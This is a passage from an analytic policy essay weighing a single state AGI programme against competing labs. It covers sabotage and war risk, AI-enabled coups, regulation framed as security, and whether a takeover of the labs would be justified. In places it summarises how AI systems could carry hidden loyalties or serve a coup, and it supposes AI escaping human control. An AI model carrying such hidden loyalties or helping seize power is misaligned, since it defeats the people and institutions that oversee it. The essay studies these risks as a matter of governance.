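Good security could upset this balance. Katzke and Futerman point out that China can keep pace if it can steal an American project's work, but has more reason to attack if it can't. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of Rendall's co-authors, adds that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. A government that achieved the security Aschenbrenner wants might therefore make war more likely.

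Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that such an attack would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over a data center that looks harmless. They think the danger would be much greater if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, or during a crisis over Taiwan, where companies make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

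The threat of sabotage is also a weaker argument against a state programme in particular than it first appears, because China would have much the same reason to fear superintelligence from a private American company, especially one that already worked for the Pentagon. A state programme would, however, have a declared national purpose and give China a single site to attack.

### Who would command the AI

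Aschenbrenner's third premise is appealing because nobody would let a chief executive command the country's nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be more powerful than those weapons. Constitutions, courts and officers who refuse unlawful orders have restrained governments for centuries, but he says the special governance arrangements at AI labs collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

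But those restraints depend on people. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains that even a dictator now needs soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to help. AI that did their work could remove that check. The paper describes three ways this might happen. The head of an institution could staff it with AI systems loyal to him alone. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that other people trusted. Or a few officials or executives could keep the best AI for weapons, strategy, persuasion and hacking to themselves until they were strong enough to seize power.

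*AI-enabled coups* identifies the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup. This supports Aschenbrenner's distrust of chief executives, but it is also a reason to worry about handing their models to a president. Aschenbrenner relies on generals to disobey illegal orders, but an AI army might have no generals who could refuse.

Several competing projects would make a coup harder. A rival company has the skill to discover a hidden loyalty in someone else's model and a commercial reason to announce it. Companies that have to sell their best models to keep up can't easily reserve them for a few insiders. The designers of a single programme could reproduce some of these safeguards by letting other companies adapt and sell its models, publishing its risk assessments and banning it from political lobbying. But a powerful programme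 might persuade the government to drop these policies.

For this reason, Forethought's best guess is that centralization would do more harm than good, though it stresses its uncertainty. That judgment also depends on its estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, is below 10 percent. A reader who put the risk at 50 percent might accept a greater danger of tyranny in return for more time, if the merger did provide it.

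Among other remedies, Davidson and colleagues suggest that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies come close to this. However, the president's June 2026 memorandum works partly against it by requiring suppliers to get approval before disabling an AI system that troops depend on. The rule sensibly prevents a company from switching off soldiers' equipment in a battle, but a company that discovered its model helping with a coup would also need permission to disable it.

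### Halting one programme or several

President Nixon's closure of the biological weapons programme supports the fourth premise well, because he only had to order his own officials to do it. But the government also restrained Anthropic and OpenAI quickly in June 2026. A merger would save the government some effort, mainly if there were many companies or one of them refused to comply.

A single programme is harder to stop when the government wants to continue. Regulators, courts and the police can act against a company that ignores a danger, but a state programme answers mainly to the president. Congress can cut off the money if it knows what the money is for, and the leaders of the Manhattan Project hid their work from Congress partly to prevent that. To address this problem, Aschenbrenner suggests involving Congress and having the Senate confirm the programme's main officials.

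Foreign partners might provide another check. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers an AI project shared between governments. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, policymakers have shown less interest in an international consortium than in a national project.

### Security language as an argument against regulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks a government that sees AI as a security matter may want less control over the companies. Both sides of the single-project debate assume it will want more. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race and can deal with the consequences afterwards, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". A government that acts on this belief gives AI a high priority in national security and places fewer restraints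 on it.

His American examples come from both politicians and companies. When President Trump took office in 2025, he withdrew his predecessor's AI order on the grounds that it threatened the country's technological leadership. OpenAI told the government that state laws could hinder competitiveness and weaken national security. Google also cited national security when it asked for federal rules to override state laws on frontier models. In China, officials describe AI as a contest between great powers. The government's 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a draft requirement for blanket licensing in advance but kept the security assessments and the political limits on content, so a government can evidently relax safety restrictions on AI while still controlling what it says.

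The Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules cause serious delay, and getting ahead adds more security than hasty development takes away. Abiri rejects all three claims, and his evidence is strongest on the first. On Chatbot Arena, a ranking of AI models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best Chinese model with downloadable weights about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public.

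A three-month lead is a small gain for giving up safety rules if AI progress continues at its present pace. It could be worth much more if AI begins to improve itself quickly, which is the scenario that advocates of racing have in mind. Short leads also weaken part of Abiri's case, because if China can match an American model within months, strict American rules delay a dangerous system by only months. He therefore wants international rules too, but he says the agreements reached so far commit countries to very little.

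The record since 2025 is mixed. Supporters of a ban on state AI laws warned that America would lose to China without it, but they still lost the vote. Abiri's argument fits the executive order of June 2026 better, since fear of hurting American companies delayed and weakened it. Yet the order to Anthropic ten days later also cited national security, this time to justify a restraint rather than weaken one. It limited which people could use a model, but not how powerful a model Anthropic could build next.

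### When a takeover would be justified

Most of these writers ask whether a state programme would work. Rita Floyd's theory of just securitization asks whether a government would be right to treat an issue as a security emergency in the first place. In *The Morality of Security* (2019), she adapts the rules that philosophers use to judge wars, and the most important of her conditions are these:

- **Real threat:** something worth protecting faces a danger to its survival that is real and sufficiently likely.
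- **Right intention:** the officials sincerely mean to protect what they say they are protecting.
- **Proportion:** they can expect to do more good than harm.
- **Chance of success:** the emergency measures have a reasonable chance of working, and a better one than the alternatives.

She also requires the measures to target the threat itself, respect basic human rights and end when the danger is over.

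Suppose scientists correctly warn that the next generation of AI will probably escape human control, and the government takes over the labs. The threat is real, and humanity is plainly worth protecting. Whether the government's intention is right depends largely on what it does next, since Floyd would judge officials' sincerity by comparing what they say with what they do. Stopping the dangerous training run would match the warning, but if officials speed it up to beat China, they are using the scientists' evidence for a different purpose. They would then have to show separately that China poses a threat grave enough to justify the risk.

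The takeover would also have to be better than the alternatives. Its risks include war and a coup, and a law that made every lab wait might provide as much time with less risk of either. A takeover could still meet this condition if the legislature could not act in time or if the companies defied the law.

In practice, officials would seldom know that the warning was sound. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that AI seeking power is a large threat to human survival or that it is no threat at all. Floyd's first condition requires a judgment about probability that experts have not settled. Under that much doubt, a temporary halt is easier to defend than a permanent state programme, because officials can lift it if the scientists turn out to be wrong.

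If a government took over the labs and moved them to army bases because it was angry with people who block data centers, the takeover would fail almost every condition. Arson can kill people and destroy expensive buildings, but it does not threaten the country's survival, and a council vote threatens nobody. Police can guard a building and prosecute an arsonist without the state taking charge of the models inside. Controlling the models would not stop anyone from setting fire to a data center. Officials who answer that delays will let China win are making an argument about China, and they should have to make it without using the protesters as evidence.

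The case is harder when a government takes over a dangerous technology mainly to escape its critics, but then handles it safely. Floyd's theory condemns this because of the motive, while many people would care more about the result. The motive still matters in practice, because officials who wanted to escape their critics have little reason to let them inspect the work, or to give up control when the danger has passed.
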